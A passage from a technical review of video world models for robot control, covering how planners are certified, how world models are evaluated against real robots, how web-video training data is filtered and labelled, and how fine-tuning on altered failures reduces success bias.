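Kim and colleagues tested the certificate on a kicked ball in a gusty wind, a simulated robot arm, and a robot that pushes blocks across a table. They varied support by changing how often the recorded robot departed from its default action, from 25% of clips down to 0.5%. They measured the planner's regret on a scale where 0 meant it took the best available action and 1 was the average for a random choice.

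In the simulated block-pushing task, the certificate approved 22% of the planner's decisions, which had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. The researchers then approved the same share of decisions by picture quality instead, using PSNR, a measure of how closely pixels match a reference video. The decisions whose videos had the highest PSNR had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others.

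Picking the higher-quality video was therefore worse than ignoring quality. Within any one trained model, PSNR had almost no relationship with regret (a rank correlation of about −0.03), so the reversal must come mostly from differences between models. In a comparison of whole models, the more realistic one also had higher regret. The ordinary model scored 22 on a standard measure of realism where lower is better, and the one that Kim and colleagues had repaired scored 80. The ordinary model's regret was 3.1 times as high.

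A model trained mostly on the default action may produce a sharp arm and table for an unusual push and still put the block in the wrong place. The block covers few pixels, but the planner's decision depends on its position. In one example, the ordinary model generated a clean video of the arm reaching its target, but the real arm missed. The repaired model's video showed a blurred arm but led to the best available action.

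More computation helped only when the recordings covered the relevant actions. With 5% of clips departing from the default, scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 reduced the ordinary model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. With 0.5%, the same increase took regret from 0.75 to 0.77. Averaging more rollouts of the same action reduces random variation in the estimate, but it doesn't correct a model that always predicts the cup will slide safely.

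The experiments also suggest that comparing actions works better than following a single prediction. Kim and colleagues included a baseline that used the same model and data but chose actions by the rules that world action models use. Averaged over four sets of tests, its regret was 0.85, 0.79 and 0.46 at low, partial and high support, compared with 0.69, 0.26 and 0.13 for the ordinary planner. The main model had only 28 million parameters, so these numbers may not carry over to a system as large as DreamZero. The certificate did work on CogVideoX-2B, a pretrained video generator, where the decisions it approved had a regret of 0.016 and the rest 0.245.

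Other comparisons of picture quality with robot performance had similar results. *Dream.exe* (2026) tested whether a robot could carry out the movements in generated videos. LTX 2.3 ranked first for physical plausibility but last on one measure of success. In *MiraBench*, Yang and colleagues found that clips with excellent motion could still show the robot failing the task, because it moved smoothly but never brought its gripper towards the target.

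The certificate can miss expectations inherited from films or tutorials. Web video contains no robot actions, so it does not add to support as Kim and colleagues define it. An inherited bias would appear only as part of ε, mixed with every other error, and only if the validation recordings included situations where it mattered. A model could pass on tabletop recordings with no people in them and still be wrong about how people take a cup.

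### When the simulator is learned

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and how it performs on hardware. In a conventional simulator, much of the gap comes from simplified physics that somebody chose and can inspect. In a learned simulator, the gap also depends on what the training data covered, so the same model may be accurate for one policy and wrong for another that moves differently. The model's errors also accumulate as a rollout gets longer.

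Researchers usually summarise agreement between simulated and real results with two numbers, which Mei and colleagues explain. The Pearson correlation measures how closely simulated and real success rates follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. Rank violation measures how often the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, and counts a mistake more heavily when their real success rates are far apart. Neither measures how close the simulated rates are to the real ones. If three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time on hardware and 50%, 70% and 90% in the simulator, the correlation is 1 and the ranking is perfect, but every estimate is 30 percentage points too high.

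Runway ran one of the larger comparisons, described in *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt and colleagues, 2026). The company tested eight policies in GWM-Robotics, a variant of its Gen-4.5 video generator, and started the simulated runs from the same conditions as earlier real tests in the public RoboArena dataset. About ten people graded the robot's progress in each of 1,450 simulated runs. The simulated and real scores correlated at 0.95. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst policies correctly, and the mistakes in between involved policies with similar real scores.

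This is good evidence that a model built on a commercial video generator can help researchers choose between policies, but eight policies are a small sample. If they were a random selection from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.74 to 0.99. Chen, Leavitt and colleagues also limit their claim to ranking policies for one type of robot arm on tabletop tasks, and say they are still working on predicting actual success rates.

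Other teams report similar agreement. Tu and colleagues tested six policies on 90 matched sessions each, and their model's estimates had a correlation of 0.983 with real success. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 for three policies on four tasks. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) ran a tougher test in *PlayWorld*, deliberately building 18 policies that varied widely in skill and in how they failed. The correlation was 0.88 for a world model trained on a robot's varied, unsupervised play. It was lower for models trained on human demonstrations, because these models often showed a failed attempt succeeding.

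That kind of error inflates scores unevenly. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted outcomes with a conventional simulator across 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. For its baseline world model, the best-fitting line was

predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087.

A policy with a true success rate of 10% would score about 18%, while one with a true rate of 90% would score 91%. Success bias therefore inflates the scores of weak policies most, because they have more failures for the model to turn into successes. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested also made tasks easier than they were on a real robot, although the comparison had only five real attempts per policy and task.

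World models sometimes rank robot policies in the wrong order. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies in five world models. When the models generated video with only two noise-removal steps, those that had learned only to reconstruct images well ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order. Two models designed to make changes over time easier to predict kept the correct order. The reversal therefore depended on the models' design and the computation available to them, so the footage is an unlikely cause.

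Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score is also a kind of search, so it can reward policies that exploit the simulator. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a fault in the simulator. Training a policy inside the simulator increases this risk, because each update favours whatever scores highly there.

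Yin and colleagues saw this happen when they trained policies inside two world models and then ran them on a real robot. In the model trained on human demonstrations, a policy exploited failures that the model did not detect, and its real success rate fell. Training inside the model that had learned from robot play improved real success by up to 65%. Both models started from the same pretrained video generator, so their pretraining footage can't explain the difference. The likely cause is the robot data, though its quantity may have contributed, since there were 30 hours of play and only six of demonstrations.

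*GigaWorld-1*, a study of more than 324,000 simulated rollout segments, found that following the robot's actions accurately over long periods mattered more to how well a model evaluated policies than short-term visual realism did. The study also concludes that pretraining helps most when it balances general knowledge with control of the particular robot. Web video can supply the general knowledge, and several companies argue that it supplies a great deal.

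### How much web video helps

Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that Praxis-1, a world action model with 27 billion parameters and publicly downloadable weights, completed 46.2% of 1,200 episodes on RoboLab-120, NVIDIA's benchmark for general-purpose robot policies. Runway lists 42.9% for FLUX 3 Action, 36.8% for Cosmos 3 Nano and 28.0% for π0.5, which is built on a vision-language model. If every system ran 1,200 independent episodes, the margin of error on a difference would be about four points, so chance could explain Praxis-1's lead over FLUX 3 Action but not its lead over the other two.

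The three best systems on that list all use video pretraining, which suggests it is compatible with strong performance. But the four systems also differ in size, design and robot data, so the scores don't show how much the video contributed.

Runway's September announcement describes a more controlled experiment. The company pretrained models from scratch on different amounts of either web video or video of remote-controlled robots, fine-tuned them, and measured how far from the target the robot placed an object. With 1,000 hours of pretraining video, Runway reports an average error of 16.1 centimetres for web video and 16.0 for robot video, a difference well within the error bars. More video of either kind reduced the error. *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, puts the error with 10 hours of video at about 18 centimetres.

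This is the most direct evidence against the idea that web video seriously misleads robots. If its staged scenes, cuts and missing failures did much damage to ordinary placing, the robot video should have produced a clearly better policy, but it didn't. However, the result is limited to one measure, and neither policy was precise, since 16 centimetres is about twice the width of a mug. Robot recordings also have faults, including a shortage of failures, so the two sources could have been equally misleading.

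Video pretraining also seems to transfer to unfamiliar robots. Runway fine-tuned Praxis-1 for Google's RT-1 robot, which was absent from the model's earlier training data. The fine-tuned model scored 80.0% on the SimplerEnv benchmark, compared with 52.4% for the original RT-1 policy. The RT-1 policy is much older than Praxis-1, so web video probably accounts for only part of the gain.

Research from outside the companies supports this. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, pretrained three models on videos of people. One proposed movements, another predicted their effects, and the third estimated how close the task was to completion. When a robot failed, the models proposed and ranked corrections, and the robot learned from the best of them. The success rate across seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81%. Training also used the robot's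 own successes and failures, so the human video doesn't explain all of the improvement, but what the models learned from it was evidently good enough to help a robot recover from mistakes.

Rhoda AI, a start-up with $450 million in early funding, treats robot control as video generation, The Robot Report says. In the company's own test, models that predicted web video better also performed better on one factory task. That is what one would expect if web video teaches physics that robots can use. But the test covered only one task, and a larger or longer-trained model might improve at both without one improvement causing the other.

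All of this evidence comes from tasks with objects. Runway's examples include putting a comb in a bag and setting a mug upside down on a tray, and neither task involves handing an object to a person. A policy can do well on such tasks even if it learned inaccurate patterns in pretraining for when people look up, how fast they walk or how firmly they grip.

Web video could still be better training data for those situations. Recordings of remote-controlled robots seldom include people, so a model trained on them alone would have little basis for predicting what a seated person will do when a robot hands them a cup. Runway's comparison could be repeated with handovers to some people who are paying attention and others who are looking at a phone. If the staged behaviour in web video were a serious problem, the policy pretrained on it should do worse with the distracted people than with the attentive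 ones, and perhaps even worse with them than a policy trained on data that includes few people.

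## Filtering and labelling the training video

Developers who train on web video already discard most of it, though usually to improve picture quality rather than to select more typical behaviour. They can also keep a questionable clip and label it, for example with its playback speed, so that the model learns from the clip without predicting that every scene will look like it.

### How NVIDIA selects video for Cosmos

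The fullest account of NVIDIA's method is *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), which presents the Cosmos-Predict2.5 models. The company started with 35 million hours of video. Software split it at the cuts, cropped black borders and dropped any piece shorter than five seconds, which left more than 6 billion clips. The clips then went through a series of checks, in this order:

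1. a score for beauty;
2. a measure of how much moves;
3. a detector of overlaid text;
4. a check for technical faults such as distortion;
5. a check for editing faults, such as poor transitions or one video playing inside another;
6. a vision-language model that looked for remaining problems;
7. a classifier of content, after which the engineers excluded video games, animation, cartoons and abstract patterns.

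Another model then wrote captions for every five-second stretch of the surviving clips. The engineers next removed clips that closely resembled one another, keeping the highest-resolution version. About 200 million clips remained. NVIDIA says about 4% of clips survived, compared with 30% in the previous version of the pipeline. The engineers then grouped the clips into 26 types of content to control how often each type appeared in training.

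The newest pipeline, for *Cosmos 3*, is similar. NVIDIA grouped the clips into 20,000 clusters and looked for duplicates within each one. Every clip is scored for beauty, technical quality and suitability for training, and about 100 tags record faults. The pipeline rejects clips with a split screen or a static picture, but only flags those with overlaid text or motion blur. The example reasons for rejection don't include animation, which earlier versions excluded. Captions now follow a fixed form with fields for subjects, lighting, camera work and movement. Of the remaining clips, 97.3% are widescreen, so there are almost no upright phone videos.

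In a later stage of training, 46.0% of the video consists of clips from the first stage that meet higher standards for resolution and aesthetic quality. Another 43.9% shows robots, driving, human activity and first-person handling of objects, and the remaining 10.1% focuses on difficult motion.

### What gets through

None of these steps checks for acting. The table shows which steps would probably catch each kind of distortion, based on NVIDIA's descriptions.

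| Footage | Step most likely to remove it | How it could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon or video game | Content classifier | The newest pipeline may keep it |
| Wire stunt or visual effect in an ordinary kitchen | Vision-language model | It looks like a normal recording |
| Cut in the middle of an action | Cut detector | The transition is gradual |
| Slow motion | Motion measure, if hardly anything moves | No step estimates playback speed |
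| Realistic acted scene | None | The picture is good and the physics is real |

The first Cosmos paper, *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), gives "unrealistic dynamics" as a reason for excluding games and animation. Its classifier learned from labels that a vision-language model assigned from eight frames of each clip. Eight frames are enough to identify a cartoon but show little about whether a cup takes twice as long to fall as it should.

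*Cosmos 3* does tell the model how much time separates the frames. Each step along the model's internal time axis has the length

step = base rate ÷ rate of this file,

so a second of video takes up the same distance whether the file has 24 or 60 frames per second. This prevents the kind of misreading that turns Earth's gravity into the Moon's. But the rate comes from the file, and a slow-motion clip saved at 24 frames per second counts as normal footage. An estimate from the pictures, such as the Visual Chronometer's, could replace the stated rate.

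Curation can also make motion in the video too fast or too slow. For Cosmos-Predict2.5, NVIDIA sped up robot recordings in which the arm moved too slowly, to make the pace consistent across datasets. If a clip runs at twice its original speed, anything the robot drops appears to fall under four times Earth's gravity. NVIDIA also added a collection of clips showing physical events, such as shattering glass and colliding balls, which people often film in slow motion. It skipped the vision-language check for that collection.

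### Filters that change behaviour

A filter can distort behaviour without examining it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all pouring clips are professional and half are home videos. Liquid spills in 2% of the professional clips and 18% of the home videos, or 10% overall. A beauty filter keeps 60% of the professional clips and 10% of the home videos. Spills then make up

(0.30 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.18) ÷ 0.35 ≈ 4.3%

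of what remains, less than half the original share. In terms of the earlier selection formula, the filter has given spills a lower survival rate than clean pours because spills are more common in plain-looking video.

There is some reason to expect this pattern in fast events. *Waver* (2025), which presents a video generator from ByteDance, explains that beautiful footage of vigorous motion is scarce because much of the available footage is documentary-style, recorded to capture the event rather than to look good. A beauty filter would tend to remove such recordings. ByteDance filled the gap with synthetic video made from attractive still images, so the new model was trained partly on motion produced by an earlier generator.

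The best measurements of filter bias concern images. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which many developers use to select training pictures. About 1.2 billion captioned pictures had passed its lowest threshold, 4.5, but only about 625,000 reached 6.5, a common standard for high quality. Captions in the smaller set mentioned women more often than chance would predict, and men less often. Websites where photographers and independent artists show their work were also more prominent there.

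Taylor and colleagues then scored pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The predictor gave a score of at least 6 to 21% of the European paintings and 8% of the photographs, but to only 7 of 30,011 pictures of Greek and Roman art and none of the 6,191 pictures of art from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. It may partly be responding to the difference between flat pictures and photographs of objects, but a developer who kept only pictures scoring at least 6 would still lose almost all the pictures from these last two groups. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), a later audit of four scoring programs, highlights Taylor and colleagues' conclusion that the predictor comes closer to measuring photorealism than beauty.

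Other scorers have different biases. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) found that a predictor trained on material from communities that share AI-generated images was biased towards non-photographic pictures. The paper's own scorer, by design, gives high marks to professional photography and film-style images and low marks to poor snapshots. That is reasonable for a tool that makes attractive pictures, but a household robot's view is much closer to a poor snapshot.

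Nobody appears to have published an equivalent audit of the scores used for video, so the size of the effect on Cosmos is unknown. Beauty scores remain common, and *Hy-Nomas* (2026), an interactive world model from October, still selects clips by motion, clarity and beauty. NVIDIA's special collection of human movement has a different bias, which favours scenes framed around a few actors over crowded ones such as a station. It includes a clip only if people appear in more than 40% of the frames, no frame has more than eight people, and at least one person fills 3% of the picture.

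Developers have tried to limit such side effects. *LTX-Video* (2025) had people choose the more attractive of two images with similar content, so the scorer trained on their choices is less likely to prefer one subject over another. *AlayaWorld* (2026) set its thresholds to preserve the typical motion of each source. Removing duplicates may even reduce success bias, because successful pours look more alike than spills do, and a strict similarity test would therefore discard more of the successful pours.

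### Does stricter selection help?

*VidaForge* (2026) tested the effect of filtering directly by training two kinds of model from scratch: a small version of the video generator Wan 2.1, and V-JEPA 2, which learns to represent video without generating it. The researchers split 716,000 clips by whether they passed a set of filters for exposure and contrast, motion, aesthetic quality, visible text and duplication. Each model trained on about 580,000 clips, counting repeats.

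| Training clips | Distinct clips | Passes through the data | Generated video (VBench score) | Action recognition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed and failed, mixed | 580,000 | 1 | 60.64 | 16.3 |
| Passed only | 290,000 | 2 | 59.74 | 15.7 |
| Random half of the mixture | 290,000 | 2 | 59.48 | 15.3 |
| Failed only | 290,000 | 2 | 59.42 | 15.1 |

The scores are averages of three training runs. Training on the clips that passed the filter instead of a random half of the mixture improved the two scores by only 0.26 and 0.40 points. Training on the whole mixture instead of a random half improved them by 1.15 and 0.94 points, even though the average quality was the same. Variety therefore mattered more than quality, and the whole mixture outscored the filtered set in every run.

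The training was short, and the generator could not yet produce coherent video consistently. With much more video available, a developer could filter strictly without repeating clips, so the advantage of the mixture might disappear. The experiment also tested filters for video quality, not filters for fiction.

Neither model controlled a robot. No published experiment appears to vary how strictly developers filter web video and measure the effect on a robot's success. Runway's comparison of web video with robot video comes closest, but it changed the source of the footage rather than the filter.

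### Labels for playback speed

*Seeing Fast and Slow*, whose speed estimator outperformed the Visual Chronometer, also shows how to use that estimator's output as labels. Slowing a clip along with its soundtrack lowers the pitch. Wu and colleagues first used such changes in pitch to find more than 8,000 moments where the speed changed, then trained a detector to recognise these moments from the pictures alone. The detector was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 80.4% for a method based on the amount of motion and 59.5% for Gemini 2.5.

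Estimating the speed itself is harder because few online videos state it. The researchers took a clip *V* of unknown speed, accelerated it by a known factor *k* to get *V*ₖ, and trained the estimator *f* to minimise

[log *f*(*V*ₖ) − log(*k* × *f*(*V*))]².

If a clip runs at a tenth of normal speed and *k* is 4, the two estimates should be 0.1 and 0.4. But estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 would also satisfy the rule, so the researchers added some clips of known speed to fix the scale. In use, the estimator predicts the clip's speed, accelerates the clip towards normal speed and predicts again, three times in all.

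On 111 videos of known speed, the estimator was typically wrong by a factor of 1.91. Effective gravity scales with the square of the speed, so it is typically off by a factor of about 3.7.

Wu and colleagues used these tools to collect 44,632 slow-motion clips and trained Wan 2.1 to generate video at a requested speed. They divided speeds from a hundredth of normal up to normal into ten steps, each covering a factor of about 1.6. During training, the model receives the step number along with the signal for how much noise to remove. For each frame, it also receives a signal for how much real time has passed, based on the frame number multiplied by the speed.

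The new model's videos showed more motion as the requested speed rose. The original Wan 2.1 barely changed its pace when given phrases such as "ultra slow-motion". On a standard measure of distance from real footage, where lower is better, the new model scored 1,114 and the original 1,267. A version trained on normal video that the researchers had slowed artificially scored 1,393, so the improvement depended on using real slow-motion footage.

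A robot developer could train on footage of all speeds and then always request normal speed. Wu and colleagues didn't measure gravity, so it is unknown whether this would correct how objects fall. Their speed labels are also coarse, since the estimator's typical error is larger than one of the ten steps, and the range doesn't include time-lapse. The estimator can also mistake deliberately slow movement, such as passing someone a hot drink, for slow motion.

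Deleting slow motion also requires a detector. Wu and colleagues collected their clips with one set to avoid false alarms. It was right about 98% of the clips it accepted as slow motion but found only 44% of the slow clips. A developer who used it unchanged to clean a dataset would leave more than half of the slow motion in place, and a looser setting would delete more normal footage. ByteDance's engineers found that motion scores miss some slow-motion clips, so they trained a separate model on more than a million clips that people had checked for faults, including abnormal speed. People agreed with 78% of its approvals.

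### Labels for acting and animation

Several video generators learn from style labels. Captions for *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) record whether a video is realistic, cinematic, 3D or animated, and end with a motion score that users can also set. *LTX-Video* captions identify real-life footage, and *Waver* labels anime, games and computer graphics. *AniMatrix* (2026), an anime generator, separates how artists draw the frames from how they make things move. Separating appearance from motion would also be useful for robots, since photorealistic effects can show a realistic kitchen in which objects move as they would in a cartoon.

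The labelling scheme in *VidaForge* has no label for acting. It has categories for animation, games and computer renderings, but it labels everything recorded by a camera "real_world", so a soap opera and a home video get the same label. Its "cinematic" and "documentary" style labels describe how a clip looks, so they don't distinguish a staged chore filmed on a phone from any other home video. Labelling by source would be more reliable, because a developer usually knows whether a clip came from a film, a stock library or people paid to perform chores.

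Even an unreliable label could help. Suppose 95% of the handover clips in a dataset are acted and 5% are ordinary, and that a firm grip follows in 95% of the acted clips and 70% of the ordinary ones. Without labels, the model learns a rate of about 94%. The robot in the earlier example lets go early whenever it expects a firm grip more than 90% of the time, so it would do so here. Now suppose a classifier labels nine clips in ten correctly. Among the clips it marks as ordinary, the rate is

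(0.05 × 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.95) ÷ 0.14 ≈ 87%.

A robot set to produce ordinary behaviour would therefore correctly hold on, even though most of the clips marked as ordinary are acted. Deleting every clip marked as acted would produce the same 87% but leave only 14% of the footage. Labelling the clips instead lets the model also learn from the other 86% how hands close around cups.

Labelling video as "acted" works only if the label changes what the model predicts about people, and no published test seems to show whether it does. The rewritten Physics-IQ prompts raised most generators' scores, partly by asking for a realistic style, which is indirect evidence that style labels can work.

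### Tracing a motion to its clips

Instead of guessing which footage causes an error, developers can try to trace it. Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, present a method called Motive. It starts with a query, a clip that shows a particular motion, such as a ball rolling. Tracking software measures how far each part of the picture moves, and Motive gives the moving parts more weight when it calculates the model's error. It then works out the gradient, the direction in which the model's weights would have to change to reduce that error. After doing the same for every training clip, it scores each one by

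influence = *g*(query) · *g*(training clip),

where each *g* is a gradient scaled to length 1. A high score means that training on the clip would push the model in the direction that improves the queried motion.

The researchers used 50 queries covering ten kinds of motion, including free fall and bouncing, to rank a pool of 10,000 clips. They then fine-tuned Wan 2.1 on the top tenth. The fine-tuned model scored 47.6% on an automatic measure of the amount of motion, compared with 39.6% for the original model, 41.3% after training on a random tenth and 42.0% after training on the whole pool. Viewers preferred its motion to the original's in 74.1% of comparisons. They preferred it to the model trained on the whole pool in 53.1% of comparisons, and preferred that model in 32.1%.

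Clips near the bottom of the rankings included cartoons, static scenes and shots in which only the camera moved. Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues explain that the simplified motion of cartoons doesn't transfer to realistic scenes. That fits the idea that a cartoon unlike any kitchen may do little harm to a household robot. However, the researchers give examples of low-ranked clips rather than a count of them, and their measures don't test whether objects fall at the right speed.

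Motive is better at choosing groups of clips than at identifying a single clip as the cause. To save computation, it examines each clip at one noise level, and the resulting ranking correlates at only 0.66 with a ranking based on ten levels. It also covers only the clips used for fine-tuning, because outsiders rarely have access to the pretraining collection. A developer with that access could use a generated video of a slow fall as the query and check whether slow-motion clips rank highly. Removing those clips and training again would show whether they caused the slow fall.

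### What removing fiction would cost

Films contain many events that people seldom record at home. Suppose that one everyday clip in 100,000 shows a person falling, but one film clip in 500 does. A collection of 200 million clips, a tenth of them from films, would then contain 1,800 falls in everyday footage and 40,000 in films. Removing the films would cut the collection by 10% and the number of falls by 96%.

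Falls in films provide some useful evidence. A stunt performer who tumbles down a staircase is subject to real gravity, and the stairs are usually solid. But films may misrepresent the speed of a fall, how often such falls happen and what the person does next. A fire in a film may be real, or an artist may have added it afterwards, in which case the flames could also mislead a model. Labels could distinguish real flames from added ones, whereas deleting all these clips would remove both.

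According to *Cosmos 3*, models see too little of some rare but important situations and often struggle with the physical interactions in them. NVIDIA therefore added synthetic video of collisions, liquids, robots, driving, people and warehouses, including encounters between workers and forklifts. Earlier versions of the pipeline excluded animation as unrealistic. These computer-generated scenes differ from animation because a simulator can calculate how a box falls, rather than leaving it to an animator who can make it fall in any way that suits the story.

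Simulators are less help with people. No equation specifies how a frightened worker reacts to a forklift, so somebody has to script the reaction or copy it from recordings, and it may be as artificial as one in a film. A labelled stunt may be better than no example for a robot that must recognise when someone has fallen, as long as the model doesn't also learn from it that people are unhurt after falling down stairs.

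## Correcting a model by further training

Only the company that trains a video model can filter or label the original training footage. Most robotics laboratories start from a finished model, so they have to change its priors by training it further on data they choose.

Each training clip moves the model's weights a small step, of size η, in the direction that reduces the error on that clip. To a first approximation, the error on some other scene then changes by

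−η × ∇L(scene) · ∇L(clip),

where ∇L is the gradient of the error. As with Motive's influence score, a positive product means that the clip also improves the prediction for the scene. If the product is zero, the prediction stays as it was, and if it is negative, the prediction gets worse, which researchers call forgetting.

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a model on robot recordings in which dropped blocks fall at normal speed. If the model predicts slow falls, these clips produce large errors, which training reduces. The recordings also include handovers, but only to laboratory staff who watch the robot and always grip the cup firmly. The handover clips match what the model learned from staged video, and training on them pushes its predicted rate of firm grips from 95% towards 100%. Nobody in the recordings looks at a phone, so the training error doesn't depend on what the model predicts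 for a distracted person. That prediction may still shift, because the model uses the same weights for every scene, but it won't necessarily become more accurate.

### Training on robot video

The OpenWAM experiments give the clearest measure of how much robot video can add to a general video model. Yu and colleagues built two robot controllers that predict a video and then the actions, using the same design, task demonstrations and final training for both. The first started from the released version of Wan 2.2, and the second from a copy they had trained further on robot video without action labels. On LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tasks with many steps, the first controller succeeded in 68.4% of attempts and the second in 97.8%.

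The two starting points differed in how they generate video as well as in their training footage. The released Wan 2.2 generates all the frames of a clip together, while the retrained copy generates them in order, a few at a time, without access to later ones. Yu and colleagues made this change during the robot-video training and say that the gain of 29.4 points measures the combined effect of the new footage and the new way of generating frames. The gain also doesn't show that Wan 2.2 had learned anything false from web video, since the model may only have lacked experience of robot arms.

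The extra training took 14 days on 32 graphics processors and used 14,640 hours of video. Nearly all the sources that Yu and colleagues list show robots or hand-held grippers manipulating objects. The one collection of ordinary human activity supplied 221 hours, or 1.5%. Such training can teach a model a lot about handling objects, but it includes few examples that could correct the model's predictions of how a person responds when offered a cup.

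### Altering actions and checking what happens

Failures are rare in a good robot's own recordings. The released version of *Cosmos Policy* failed in only 238 of the 8,000 simulated attempts that Xu and colleagues ran. Their correction method, CureWM, produces failures much faster. It keeps the opening of a successful demonstration, alters the rest in the ways that *MiraBench* does, and runs the altered sequence to check whether it fails. It then adds both the sequences that fail and those that still succeed to the training data. The model's design and training objective stay the same.

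The main test of CureWM added 242 failures and 580 successes to the 2,000 recordings in the official training data. The baseline was a copy of the model that received the same amount of further training on the official data alone. It gave a success score above 0.5 to 79.5% of the 484 failures kept out of training. Four separately trained CureWM models did so for 30% to 43% of them, with an average of 38%.

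A model could achieve this by giving every action a lower score. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured

gap = average of [score(successful action) − score(failing action)].

The gap was 0.003 for the baseline and 0.282 for the main CureWM model, so the CureWM model had learned to tell many failures from successes. The table compares the two models on four groups of simulated tasks. The altered runs used in training all came from LIBERO-Goal. AUROC measures how well the scores separate successful actions from failing ones, with 0.5 as chance. A false alarm is a successful action with a score of 0.5 or less.

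| Tasks | Version | Failures scored as successes (%) | AUROC | False alarms (%) | Robot's task success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Baseline | 79.5 | 0.495 | 31.0 | 96.4 |
| LIBERO-Goal | CureWM | 30.2 | 0.743 | 38.0 | 94.8 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Baseline | 64.0 | 0.522 | 36.3 | 95.6 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | CureWM | 47.7 | 0.629 | 35.0 | 96.2 |
| LIBERO-Object | Baseline | 53.8 | 0.466 | 57.4 | 99.0 |
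| LIBERO-Object | CureWM | 37.4 | 0.587 | 59.4 | 99.8 |
| LIBERO-10 | Baseline | 2.5 | 0.483 | 99.1 | 96.2 |
| LIBERO-10 | CureWM | 2.5 | 0.493 | 99.4 | 95.4 |

Some of the improvement carried over to LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, but almost none carried over to LIBERO-10 (also called LIBERO-Long), where both versions gave low scores to nearly everything. The scoring rule may be partly responsible, because it multiplies the value of a success by 0.99 for each remaining step. If the rule works as described, a success more than 69 steps away should score below 0.5 even when the prediction is perfect. However, AUROC doesn't depend on the 0.5 threshold, and a value of 0.493 means the model's scores did not separate successes from failures on the long tasks.

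The extra false alarms on LIBERO-Goal came mostly from runs in which the researchers tilted the robot's wrist. When these runs succeeded, CureWM wrongly predicted failure 68% of the time, compared with 35% for the baseline. The model seems to have learned, in part, to treat a tilted wrist as a sign of failure. Its AUROC for tilted wrists still rose from 0.41 to 0.72. It also improved greatly on weak grips and early releases, but hardly changed on overshooting, shaking or slips during carrying.

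Better predictions did not raise task success, which averaged 96.80% for the baseline and 96.55% for CureWM across the four groups. The baseline's high score left little room for improvement, but using the model to select among several proposed actions in another simulator, RoboCasa, also brought no clear benefit.

### Which failures teach the most

Xu and colleagues also compared their altered runs with the robot's own failures. They trained one model on 140 altered runs and another on 140 of the robot's own failures, with the same number per task and all else equal. The gap in scores between successes and failures was 0.124 with the altered runs and 0.014 with the robot's own failures. Training on the robot's own failures had lowered the scores of good and bad actions almost equally.

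An altered run and its original share the same opening, so the later difference in outcome must come from the actions. The robot's own failures, however, differed from its successes starting with the first movement. This fits the argument that a model learns to use the action only when similar situations lead to different results. The failures also differed in type and timing, so other explanations are possible.

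Checking the outcome of each altered run also mattered. The researchers trained another version with every altered run labelled a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. It gave high scores to only 10.3% of the failures used in training, compared with 16.9% for CureWM, but it also gave successful actions an average score of just 0.147. On new failures, it did much worse than CureWM, scoring 57.9% as successes. Measuring only success bias on the training examples would therefore have favoured the worse model.

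Further training improved the generated video less than the scores. On 231 of the held-out failures, the share with high success scores fell from 72.7% to 28.1%. The share whose predicted video ended closer to success than to failure fell only from 55.8% to 45.0%. For tilted wrists, 81.6% of the videos still ended closer to success. A robot that acts on the video rather than the score would therefore get only part of the correction.

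### Failures on a real arm

Xu and colleagues also tested CureWM on a real robot arm that picked up a cup and put it down, this time with a different world model, Ctrl-World. They altered 40 demonstrations to make 140 runs, of which 107 failed. CureWM trained on 90 failures, 24 altered successes and 31 ordinary successes, while the baseline trained on the ordinary successes alone. For each of 30 new failures, the researchers compared each model's predicted final picture with real pictures of a success and a failure. The baseline's prediction was closer to the success in 27 cases (90%), and CureWM's was in 10 (33%).

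Three people who didn't know which model had made each clip judged half of these failures. By majority vote, none of CureWM's 15 predictions showed a success. Before the correction, 8 of 15 did, though those came from the model before its final training, not from the baseline. The picture-based measure had counted 6 successes for CureWM and 13 for the earlier model, so it probably exaggerates how much bias remains.

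CureWM also trained on more varied recordings than the baseline, 145 compared with 31. Adding only the altered successes to the baseline left all 15 predictions in the first half of the test closer to success, so the failures were probably essential to the correction. The correction didn't carry over to picking up a coloured cube. Training on cube failures helped slightly, but training on cup failures beforehand gave no benefit.

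Near misses are especially useful because they look very similar to successes. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on successes and near misses, and measured how often its videos showed the correct outcome. Without the near misses, accuracy fell from 92% to 60% and from 90% to 66% on two simulated tasks, and from 90% to 54% on real recordings. They then trained a robot policy inside the model, collected new attempts on the real robot, updated the model and repeated the training. After two rounds, success rose from 13.3% to 50.0% at placing a cup and from 26.7% to 53.3% at pushing a cube. Each success rate was measured over 30 real attempts.

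In the first round, the policy exploited an error in the model by moving the gripper in front of the cube. The model didn't yet predict the effect of that movement correctly, and recordings of the policy's own mistakes helped fix this. A correction can therefore become outdated as soon as the robot's behaviour changes.

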